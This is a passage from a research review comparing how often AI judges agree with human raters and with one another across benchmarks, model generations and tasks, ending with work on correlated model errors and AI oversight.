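Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, made a similar swap with five raters who had judged explanations of commonsense answers. The stronger models mostly kept agreement steady or raised it slightly. The researchers interpret a rise more cautiously, as a sign that the model fits in with the raters and leans toward the majority, which they say makes the labels less diverse.

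The two readings are compatible when an item has a correct answer that most people get right, because leaning toward the majority then makes a judge more accurate. Omar and colleagues could check this on one set of images with known labels, where the average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This check isn't possible with preference labels. If 60% of people like a warm answer and 40% like a brisk one, a judge that always picks the warm one raises the panel's agreement but leaves out the minority's preference.

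For studies where variety of opinion matters, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which fails a model that makes the panel agree too much. They also acknowledge that no test based on human labels can expose a bias that the raters and the model share.

Brassard and colleagues also tested a panel of two people and a model. Its majority verdict correlated at 0.83 with the verdict of all five people, compared with 0.89 for a panel of three people. The comparison somewhat favours the third person, whose vote had helped to form the five-person verdict. Still, it suggests that a model that agrees well with the panel may not be equal to another human member.

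### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on a more factual task. Three experts had compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass the first step of the test, a model's scores had to correlate with the experts' average at 0.80 or higher. This screens out poor judges, but it is a low threshold, because a fourth expert would correlate with that average at about 0.85. That estimate is calculated from the three experts' agreement with each other, which was about 0.79 on weighted kappa, a measure that behaves much like a correlation.

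Correlation also misses a judge that is consistently too harsh. Han and colleagues give the example of a model that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. The second step therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which the researchers calculate between the model and each expert separately and then average. They compare the result with the kappas between the experts:

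z = (model's average kappa − experts' average kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the experts' kappas

A model with a z-score between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. Of those 27, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

The four super-consistent models have kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, slightly above the human baseline of 0.801. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be either more reliable than people or too simple in its judgements. Under the majority argument, any judge with the same standards as the experts and fewer lapses would also have a small lead like this.

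The z-scores need careful reading, partly because three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three numbers. The experts' average in the formula also cannot be the published 0.801, because Llama-3.1-70B has a lower kappa, 0.798, but a positive z-score, +0.61. Qwen3-30B has a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of almost exactly zero, so the human average is near 0.78. Han and colleagues explain that this average changes with the model in the group, perhaps because it then includes each expert's agreement with that model. With 0.801 as the average and a similar spread, only about half of the 27 models would still qualify.

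### When a rater would accept either verdict

All these calculations assume that a rater's label expresses what the rater thinks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks where this assumption fails because more than one verdict is reasonable. For instance, whether a joke is toxic may depend on who tells it to whom. A rater asked for a yes or no must then pick one, even if both seem defensible.

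Suppose raters are asked whether a joke is harmful. They all find both answers reasonable, but when they have to choose, 80% answer "no" and 20% answer "yes". Two raters picked at random then agree 68% of the time. An AI judge that also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "yes" matches only 20% of the raters. A judge that rates "no" as the only reasonable answer matches 80%, so it gets the higher agreement rate even though it wrongly rules out "yes".

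Guerdan and colleagues instead propose letting people and judges select every option they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Their statistical model separates three reasons why human labels vary. People may interpret the item differently, make careless errors, or resolve the same doubt in different ways. In the model, each item has a distribution of the response sets that raters would give if they worked carefully. One table of probabilities describes how errors distort those sets, and another describes how raters choose a single answer from a set. Applying both tables to the original distribution gives the distribution of labels that a researcher usually sees.

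To choose between judges, the researcher compares each judge's distribution with the human one and checks whether both would lead to the same decision, such as hiding a comment if at least half of the raters would call it toxic. The researcher also checks whether the judge overestimates or underestimates how common toxic comments are. Guerdan and colleagues tried this with five commercial models on a public set of online comments. The judge chosen using the usual agreement measures performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen using their own method.

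Most existing datasets record only one answer per rater for each item, so a researcher using this method has to estimate how many of the people who said "no" would also have accepted "yes". The model also assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve doubts in the same way. Asking a sample of raters for every answer they would accept would be more direct, and would show whether low agreement between humans on a task reflects opposing views or raters who would have accepted either answer.

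### Borrowed yardsticks

If agreement between humans depends this much on the items, the raters and the question, a rate from one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. Yet *MindTailor* compares its AI judges of emotional support with the human-human agreement rates from MT-Bench, which are 63% with ties and 81% without. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 64% of exact verdicts and on 74% when only the direction of the preference counted. The paper therefore describes the judge as matching the 63% rate and falling slightly short of the 81% rate.

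Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology provide a closer comparison, because they rated the same kind of responses. The reliability of their average rating was 0.645, which implies about 0.27 for a single evaluator if all five rated every response. These figures measure the reliability of ratings on a scale, so they do not convert directly into an agreement rate. But they suggest that people differ much more about emotional support than the MT-Bench figures indicate, and that 74% may be better than it looks.

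Across the 20 datasets in the study by Omar and colleagues, agreement among people, corrected for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.01 for preferences between clips of synthetic speech to 0.90 for labels about loneliness. It was 0.28 for MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers. When people barely agree with each other, matching them means very little. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass the replacement test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

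The ceiling can also move over time if raters' preferences become more alike. Suppose that raters pick the more popular answer 80% of the time, and that some years later, with the same pairs of answers, they pick it 90% of the time. Human-human agreement rises from 68% to 82%, and the highest rate at which a judge can agree with a rater rises from 80% to 90%. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would gain ten points without changing its verdicts.

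## What happened when newer models were scored against people

People's tastes can change between model generations, so the simplest way to see whether the models have changed is to score them all against the same fixed set of human labels. Any rise in agreement can then come only from the models or from how researchers score them.

### Twenty-one judges on three public tests

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They used 21 judges from nine providers. The oldest, Mixtral 8x22B, dates from April 2024, and the newest, MiniMax M2.7, from March 2026.

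Each judge completed three tests. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preference votes. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs, each with a label marking the objectively correct answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) built these pairs from difficult existing datasets. According to *GRP* (2025), which uses the same 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

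The third test, RewardBench, has 2,981 pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Its usual software always shows the chosen answer first, so the right label is A for every pair. Observed and expected agreement then both equal the share of A verdicts, so kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order to avoid this.

Many of the newer models can reason at length before they answer. Norman and colleagues switched this off where they could, partly because long reasoning can use up the space for the verdict. Two Gemini models could still reason a little, and GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7 had no restriction on reasoning. The results therefore probably understate what the newest models can do, especially in mathematics.

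The table gives agreement rates excluding the raters' ties, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. The yearly averages are simple means of the published figures.

| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's main models** | | | |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 83.2% (0.451) | 66.7% (0.309) | 88.3% (0.745) |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 83.0% (0.451) | 75.1% (0.487) | 90.6% (0.809) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 83.6% (0.457) | 81.2% (0.606) | 94.0% (0.879) |
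| **Average by year of release** | | | |
| Four models from 2024 | 82.1% (0.426) | 66.6% (0.297) | 86.5% (0.704) |
| Nine models from 2025 | 83.1% (0.442) | 78.5% (0.549) | 91.5% (0.815) |
| Eight models from 2026 | 83.5% (0.456) | 86.1% (0.688) | 93.3% (0.859) |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges agree with human raters between 78.8% and 85.1% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, has the lowest rate. On JudgeBench, the same judges score from 64.5% to 96.4%, and the newer ones are mostly at the top. But JudgeBench labels come from known answers, so the newer judges' higher scores there show better accuracy, not closer agreement with people.

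On MT-Bench, scores changed least across generations for OpenAI's models. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement rose from 82.9% to 84.9% and kappa from 0.447 to 0.511. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also has a higher kappa than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.484 against 0.440), although its agreement rate is less than a percentage point higher. If kappa includes ties, as seems likely, the higher kappas may come partly from newer models calling ties more like people do. These gains are small next to the one on JudgeBench, where kappa for the same two Gemini models rose from 0.603 to 0.841.

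### Why 2023 is an awkward starting point

GPT-4's 85% agreement rate from 2023 excludes every pair on which its verdict changed with the order of the answers. The 2026 rates include such pairs, so the 85% isn't directly comparable to them, even though the figures are similar.

The difference could amount to a few percentage points. In a separate run, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers switched order. If it matched the raters on half of those pairs, dropping them would raise its agreement from 83.6% to about 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5%, so under the same assumption its agreement would rise from 84.9% to about 86%. These estimates are probably too high, because such changes are likely to be most common on pairs that raters called ties, and the agreement rate already excludes those. Still, the 2026 models may be slightly ahead of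 GPT-4 under the 2023 rule.

The 2026 rates may also leave out more ties than Norman and colleagues describe. On JudgeBench, where the labels contain no ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 96.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.841. With two equally common labels, 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93. The two figures are consistent if the percentage leaves out roughly 5% of pairs, on which the judge called a tie or gave no usable verdict, and kappa counts those pairs as disagreements. If the MT-Bench percentages also leave out the judges' ties, their method is closer to the 2023 one than the description suggests.

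JudgeBench scores from different papers are also hard to combine. *GRP* counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The safest comparison is within the 2026 study, which applied one protocol to every model and found almost no gain on MT-Bench from 2024 to 2026.

### What could keep the line flat

GPT-4o may already have agreed with the 2023 votes about as often as any judge could. Because the raters disagreed with each other, the highest possible agreement rate is somewhere between 81% and 89%. If it is 89%, GPT-4o gave the more popular verdict on about 92% of pairs and GPT-5.4 on about 93%, and both could still gain about six points of agreement. If it is nearer 81%, there may be no room for either model to improve on this measure.

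Models may still be able to agree with people more often, even though so many stop at the same level. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight large models did worse than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human preferences. So the large models had missed something predictable in the raters' choices, at least about advertising. The small model may have partly learned the habits of one group of raters, but that would also count as agreement. Training a judge on half of the MT-Bench votes and testing it on the other half would better show how much agreement could still rise on that benchmark.

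Another possibility is that the votes are too noisy to register an improvement. Suppose raters carelessly enter the wrong verdict on a share *e* of pairs, regardless of which pairs the judge gets wrong. Then

gain in agreement = gain in accuracy × (1 − 2e)

GPT-5.4 is 14.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o on JudgeBench. If carelessness made 10% of the votes on MT-Bench wrong, a gain of that size would still appear there as 11.6 points. To shrink it to the 0.4 points in the table, nearly 49% of the votes would have to be wrong, and the raters agreed with each other far too often for their votes to be that close to random. Careless votes therefore can't explain the small gain, and the models must have improved little on these pairs, at least by the raters' standards.

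If many raters tended to make the same error, such as choosing a confident answer with a wrong sum, a judge that learned to check the sum would lose agreement on those pairs. It could gain agreement on other pairs and end up with the same overall rate. Separate results for the mathematics, coding and writing questions would help show whether this happened, and they could be calculated from the individual verdicts that Norman and colleagues plan to release.

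The votes may also be out of date, since people who have used chatbots for three years might now choose differently from the graduate students of 2023. If newer models had followed a change in taste, their agreement with the old votes should have fallen, but on these answers the models of 2026 agree with the 2023 raters about as often as the models of 2024 did. The old votes can't show whether people's preferences have changed since.

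The remaining possibility is that models have become better at checking facts but not at predicting what people like. Results in *JudgeProfile* (2026) fit this. Seven recent models scored between 71% and 94% on JudgeBench, but only between 59% and 66% on Arena-Expert, a set of human votes on demanding prompts. Kimi K3 scored highest on JudgeBench (93.5%) and lowest on Arena-Expert (59.0%), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest on JudgeBench (71.4%) and in the middle on Arena-Expert (61.9%). The models that were better at finding the correct answer were not generally better at matching votes. The low Arena-Expert scores could still reflect disagreement among the voters, since strong chatbots often give answers of similar quality.

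Better evidence comes from questions on which people agree with each other but AI judges disagree with them. *EUDAIMONIA* followed its 90-case study with a larger one, in which pairs of people labelled 180 chatbot replies, 20 for each of nine kinds of undesirable behaviour. On whether a reply flattered the user, two people agreed 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a person 70% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so 65% of the time. Disagreement between people cannot explain a gap of 20 points or more. On whether the chatbot had invented personal details about itself, a much more factual question, people agreed 95% of the time and the judges agreed with them 87.5% to 97.5% of the time. Each human figure rests on only 20 replies, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the contrast between the two questions is large.

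Limited room for improvement and gains mainly in checking facts probably both contribute. Most pairs of 2023 answers may have been easy enough for GPT-4o to judge, and better arithmetic would not help a judge much with the other pairs if the choice depends on tone or length.

### Whether the models had seen the labels

Once frozen labels are public, they can also end up in the text that later models train on, a problem known as contamination. A model could then repeat a rater's verdict from memory and appear to share the rater's taste.

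The MT-Bench votes have been public since 2023, before any of the 21 judges came out. Newer models have had more opportunities to be trained on them, yet their agreement has barely risen. So contamination has probably not added much to the rates between 2024 and 2026. It could still have raised every model's rate, including GPT-4o's, by a similar amount, which would not show up in the trend.

The risk is more serious for JudgeBench, because scores did rise. Tan and colleagues published the test in October 2024, after the release of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B but before the release of the other 18 judges. The questions come from existing datasets, so a model may also know the correct answer from those and pick it out without assessing either response.

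JudgeBench's publication alone did not raise scores. Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024 and scored 66.4%, about the same as the three older models. Qwen 3 8B, from April 2025, scored 64.5%. Both are fairly small and might memorise less than the largest models, so their scores do not rule out contamination in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. But those two kept their verdicts on about 98% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers changed, whereas GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38%. Much of the earlier models' difficulty came from verdicts that could depend on answer order.

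Keeping some labels secret is a more direct check. In May 2026, *EUDAIMONIA*, a test of chatbot behaviour, published the opening messages of conversations but kept a set of longer conversations hidden. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the two lowest rates of undesirable behaviour on the public messages and on the hidden conversations, so their progress was not limited to material they could have been trained on. Researchers could test AI judges the same way by publishing half of a set of human votes and checking whether a new model agrees more often with that half.

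### Other fixed sets of human labels

The table of judges in *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test of how well chatbots follow instructions, begins with earlier models. Four crowd workers compared two answers to each of about 650 instructions. The developers scored each worker by comparing their choices with the majority choice of the other three. They scored models the same way, so the human and machine figures are comparable.

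| Judge | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | 64.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 57.3% |
| Claude (2023) | 65.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023), four set-ups | 65.3% to 69.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023), three set-ups | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 67.5% |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 62.2% |

Agreement rose with GPT-4 and then stopped rising, although the series ends in 2024. The prompt can also affect agreement. GPT-4's results differ by four points between set-ups, more than GPT-4 and Llama 3 differ under similar set-ups. Comparing two model generations with different prompts could therefore show a rise or fall that the models didn't cause.

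A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with human raters at a rate within four percentage points of a crowd worker's. The developers suggest that this reflects a bias in the workers, who often favour style over factual accuracy. A judge can raise its agreement rate by sharing that bias. When the lengths clearly differed, Llama 3 70B chose the longer answer 79% of the time, while people chose it 64% of the time.

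By the two-verdict arithmetic, a crowd worker's 65.7% is compatible with a best possible score on this set of anywhere from about 66% to 83%. *AlpacaEval* also estimates why each judge disagrees with people. For the best GPT-4 set-up, the judge's most frequent verdict differed from the most frequent human verdict on 28% of instructions. That is probably an overestimate, since four labels are too few to establish what most people would choose. If even half of it is real, GPT-4 systematically preferred different answers from people on many instructions, but still matched the majority slightly more often than a person did because it was more consistent than people are with each other.

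Two other studies found mixed results for newer and larger models. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three models on several older datasets and found that newer and larger models generally did better, though results depended heavily on the dataset. On SummaC, which tests whether a summary is consistent with its source, Llama 3.1 did very badly, while the newer Qwen 3 clearly beat programs built for the task. SummaC is close to a checkable task, so the gain there resembles the one on JudgeBench. Han and colleagues scored 54 models against experts and found that size did not determine which ones matched people. Their best "human-like" judges include models with 30 to 72 billion parameters, well below the largest in use.

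### Fresh labels from 2025 and 2026

Studies that collected new human ratings can't be lined up to show a trend, because each used its own task, raters and items. But several report both how often an AI judge agreed with a person and how often two people agreed with each other.

In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), experts and an AI judge answered the same rubric questions about plans for analysing health data. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compared a model's work with a professional's, and OpenAI trained an automated grader to predict their choices. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares the marks that people and a judge gave to answers on business cases. In *MKA* (2026), which also covers professional tasks, three experts and a judge marked each piece of work pass or fail on one criterion at a time.

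| Study | What counts as agreement | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, August 2025 | Same answer to a rubric question | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| *GDPval*, October 2025 | Same choice between two pieces of work | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, July 2026 | Marks within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, 2026, 90 replies | Same yes-or-no label | 86.7% | 88.9% |
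| *EUDAIMONIA*, 2026, 180 replies | Same yes-or-no label | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| *MKA*, November 2026 | Same pass-or-fail verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Judges' agreement with people mostly follows people's agreement with each other. Between *GDPval* and *MKA*, about a year apart, judges' agreement with people on professional work rose from 66% to 96%, and agreement between people rose almost as much, from 71% to 99.8%. Both papers use the same formula for agreement, but it is much easier to agree on whether a report meets a specific criterion than on which of two reports is better.

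*GDPval*'s comparisons are hard even for specialists. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review one piece of work. When other experts re-examined cases that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5, so a grader that matches such experts 66% of the time may be doing quite well.

*MKA* has the highest agreement rate in the table, but its judge is not the closest to human performance. The judge disagreed with a person on 3.8% of comparisons, while two people disagreed on 0.2%, so almost all of the judge's disagreements were on criteria where the experts were unanimous. The gaps between the two columns also do not shrink over time. The smallest is from August 2025, when the judge matched the experts.

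Agreement with the same labels can vary greatly between judges. In *EUDAIMONIA*'s larger study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 82.2% in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.4% and GPT-5.4 71.7%. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 is only about one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the larger gap on *EUDAIMONIA* may come from its rubrics, which the developers revised until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. High agreement between people and a judge can therefore result partly from fitting the rubrics to that judge.

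*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) again found more agreement on factual matters than on style. Three experts compared each of 100 pairs of research plans, and GPT-5 with reasoning matched their majority preference 75.3% of the time. The study's three AI judges agreed with the experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry it out. At least one of these judges used reasoning, so switching it off is not the only reason that models struggle with such questions.

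Only one of the fresh-label studies directly compares an older and a newer model from the same company. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents, on measures such as accuracy and the number of turns needed to recover from a mistake. They divided the average human score by each model's average. Across ten measures, two industries and three set-ups, GPT-5's average was closer to the human one in 32 of 60 cases and GPT-4.1's in 24, and they tied in four. GPT-4.1 was closer every time on the safe handling of irreversible actions.

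This is weak evidence of progress. Comparing averages also has limits, because two sets of scores can have the same average even if they differ on every conversation. The human averages come from just one of the three annotators, and the three differed considerably on some measures.

An AI judge of fiction can diverge far from people on new stories even after passing a test on older human ratings. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge built from Llama and Qwen models and tuned on human ratings of 97 older stories, where its scores correlated with people's at 0.644. The judge then evaluated 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. Seven students of English and psychology chose between the same stories without knowing which model had written them.

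In the 20 pairs of stories from DeepSeek models, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story 95% of the time, while the students gave that model 42.9% of their votes. Over all 60 pairs, which also included GPT-5 against GPT-4o, the judge chose the reasoning model 59 times, and the students gave it 55.2% of their votes.

Two students made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% or so expected by chance. No judge could have matched such divided readers very often, so a low agreement rate would not by itself mean that the judge was poor. But the judge was nearly unanimous where the students were split, which is a problem. It gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may explain part of its preference for GPT-5, but DeepSeek's two models wrote sentences of similar length.

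Most of the judge's components were Llama models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026, but better evidence about reusing old labels. The 97 older stories included work by much weaker models, and the differences in quality were large enough for readers to see fairly reliably. A judge could do well on those stories by recognising bad writing, but that was little help once both stories were competent.

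## How far judges agree with each other compared with people

On MT-Bench, models from 2024 and 2026 matched people about equally often, but this doesn't show how alike the models have become. If every AI judge disagrees with people on the same items, a panel of judges will look reliable because its members agree, even though they are all making the same mistakes. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to measure how much two judges agree, how much two people agree, and how much a judge agrees with a person, all on the same material.

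### Which sentences matter

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared models with people who had not been given a task. Their company, Glasp, runs a website where readers highlight passages in web documents to remember or quote them. By default, readers don't see each other's highlights. The study covers 120 documents and 2,523 sets of highlights, where each set is one reader's marks on one document.

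Eighteen models from 11 companies ranked every sentence in each document by importance, and the researchers kept each model's top fifth. They randomly sampled the same number of sentences from each reader's highlights and left out readers who had marked too few.

Simply counting shared sentences would exaggerate agreement, because two readers who both tend to mark early sentences will overlap whatever those sentences contain. The researchers therefore estimated how many sentences two sides would share by chance if each chosen sentence were swapped for one of similar length at a similar point in the document. They then calculated

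excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences shared by chance) ÷ sentences each side chose

The median document has 70 sentences, of which each reader or model chose 14. Two human readers had 4.1 choices in common, and position and length account for about 3.5 of those. Dividing the remaining 0.6 by 14 gives an excess agreement of 0.04. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 choices in common, and position and length account for about 5.9, so their excess agreement was 0.20.

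| Who is compared | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two models from 2024 | 0.056 |
| Two models from 2026 | 0.178 |
| A 2024 model and a reader | 0.013 |
| A 2026 model and a reader | 0.037 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| The consensus of six readers and another reader | about 0.056 |

Models' agreement with readers and with each other both roughly tripled between the two generations. But agreement with readers only rose to the level found between two readers, while two models from 2026 agree more than four times as much as two readers do. The last row is an estimate, from just 15 documents, of how well anything could predict a reader from what other readers mark. The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.047.

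Nakayashiki and Watanabe then tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all released after they had finished the analysis. The models' agreement with readers ranged from 0.029 to 0.042, so none clearly exceeded the human level. Their median agreement with the strongest models in the original group was 0.224.

Something other than release date may explain the rise between generations. Four of the five models from 2024 were open and none was among the largest and strongest of its time, while five of the six from 2026 were closed and three were in that top tier. The researchers therefore call the trend suggestive. Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) gives another reason for caution. He gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree" and measured how conventional their answers were. Newer releases gave more conventional answers in four of six major model families, but recent Claude models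 gave less conventional ones. He found no clear overall trend when he compared small models only with other small models, and flagships only with other flagships.

The gap between models and readers also depends on how the researchers shortened the lists. They kept each model's top choices but took a random selection from everything each reader had marked. When they selected from GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's lists at random too, agreement between the two models fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved their lead over two readers. The difference in method probably also raises model-reader agreement relative to reader-reader agreement, because random selection can drop the best choices from only one list in a model-reader pair but from both lists in a reader-reader pair.

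A more basic difference is that the models were asked about importance, while the readers had no instruction. A student and a journalist may highlight different sentences because they want different things from the page. The researchers could not give the readers the models' instruction, but they did ask a model to predict what a reader would mark. Its choices changed considerably, but they matched real readers slightly less well than before (0.023 against 0.030). So being asked about importance does not by itself explain the models' poor match with readers.

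### The same answers, scored by judges and people

AI judges and human raters normally score the same answers on the same criteria, as they do in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, so that study is a closer guide to their behaviour. It includes 42 judges, 27 of them trained or adjusted variants, but its three-way comparison uses only five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and three human raters, on 1,182 of the Indian-language answers described earlier.

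The first three columns of figures are the published correlations, each between two individuals. The last column is the correlation expected between a judge and a person if judges and people were responding to the same thing.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge and person, if both track the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
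| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |

The last column follows from a simple model. Suppose every score is a mixture of the answer's real quality and the scorer's own random error. Then

expected judge-person correlation = √(judge-judge correlation × person-person correlation)

On linguistic acceptability, two judges correlate at 0.36, exactly as two people do, so the judges are about as consistent as the people. If both groups' ratings reflected the same thing, a judge and a person should also correlate at 0.36, but they correlate at only 0.207, or 58% of that. Random error can't explain the shortfall, because the expected 0.36 already allows for it. Each group must therefore share something that the other doesn't.

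On task quality, which a rater can verify, the correlation between judges and people is 83% of the expected figure. The contrast resembles the one between JudgeBench and MT-Bench. For hallucinations, the figure falls in between, at 67%. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, which is debatable because someone with the right sources could check whether an answer invents a fact.

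In the individual health questions examined, the judges rewarded medically complete answers, whereas people gave more weight to whether the advice was affordable and reassuring. This shared preference among judges is a plausible reason they agree more with each other than with people, though the evidence is a small number of examples. The gap also varies by language. The correlation between two judges exceeded that between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

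In other comparisons too, judges agreed with each other more than with people, though the evidence varies in strength. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, judges correlated at about 0.83 with each other and about 0.65 with individual people. People agreed with each other at 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, so the judges were not far below the human level on this task, where answers are fairly easy to check. In the human rights study by Raina and colleagues, three judges scored how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had handled each step of the legal test. The judges' alpha was 0.41, against 0.09 for the three law students, and each judge correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. But the students gave nearly every step a 4 or 5 out of 5, so these low figures partly reflect lopsided scores, as the students' kappa did. This is weaker evidence than the Indian-language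 scores, where two people agreed reasonably well and the judges still missed part of what they agreed on.

### Why more judges don't solve it

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the gap as an angle. Imagine each judge's list of scores as an arrow. A correlation of 1 between two sets of scores corresponds to an angle of 0° between their arrows, 0.5 to 60° and 0 to 90°. (The correlation is the cosine of the angle.)

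Averaging several judges adds their arrows together. The parts that point in different directions cancel out, leaving the direction they have in common, which the paper calls their shared axis. If that axis pointed at the human scores, a large enough panel would be an excellent substitute for people. On linguistic acceptability, a panel of all five judges was 67.6° from the average of two raters, slightly worse than one other person, who was 64.4° from it. A single judge was 75.4° from it.

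The averaging formula used earlier for human raters can estimate how well a larger panel would agree with one more person. The table gives these expected correlations, calculated from the published correlations between individuals.

| Whose scores are averaged | One | Five | An unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic acceptability** | | | |
| AI judges | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Other people | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
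| **Task quality** | | | |
| AI judges | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Other people | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On linguistic acceptability, an unlimited panel of judges like these would be about as good as one more person. Mukherjee and colleagues go further, concluding from their own extrapolation that no panel of judges, however large, would match a single person on either subjective criterion. That is probably too pessimistic for hallucinations, where the formula gives 0.40 for an unlimited panel and 0.36 for a single person. But a large panel of people would reach 0.60 there too, so averaging leaves most of the gap between judges and people.

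Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem in votes. Nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it departed from the majority of them. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

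effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would count as only 2.6 independent votes, whereas Kohli estimates that ten people count as four to six, depending on the dataset. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Mixing judges from different companies hardly helped, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

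When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they were split. Unanimous judges still differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. A developer would be seriously mistaken to infer near-certainty from the judges' agreement.

Shared errors can also bias a result in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used four judges to assess whether medical answers dealt properly with missing information. The stricter of its clinicians approved 52% of 50 answers, and every judge approved significantly more, by 14 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was too lenient by that clinician's standard in 16 cases and too strict in one. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, since any judge would tend to look lenient beside the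 stricter clinician. But taking a majority vote of four lenient judges doesn't remove their shared leniency, and a developer relying on that vote would overestimate how safe the medical model is.

High agreement among judges is therefore not evidence that they agree with people. A developer who wants to know whether a panel of judges can replace human raters has to compare the panel's judgments with those of human raters.

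### Do better models make the same mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve, using 130 models and multiple-choice questions. If they do, panels of AI judges will become less useful just as people come to rely on them more.

Two very accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy predicts. If two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and they will pick the same wrong answer another 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4), for an expected agreement of 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.40. This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but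 chance agreement is calculated from the models' accuracy. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly disagree still count as fairly similar.

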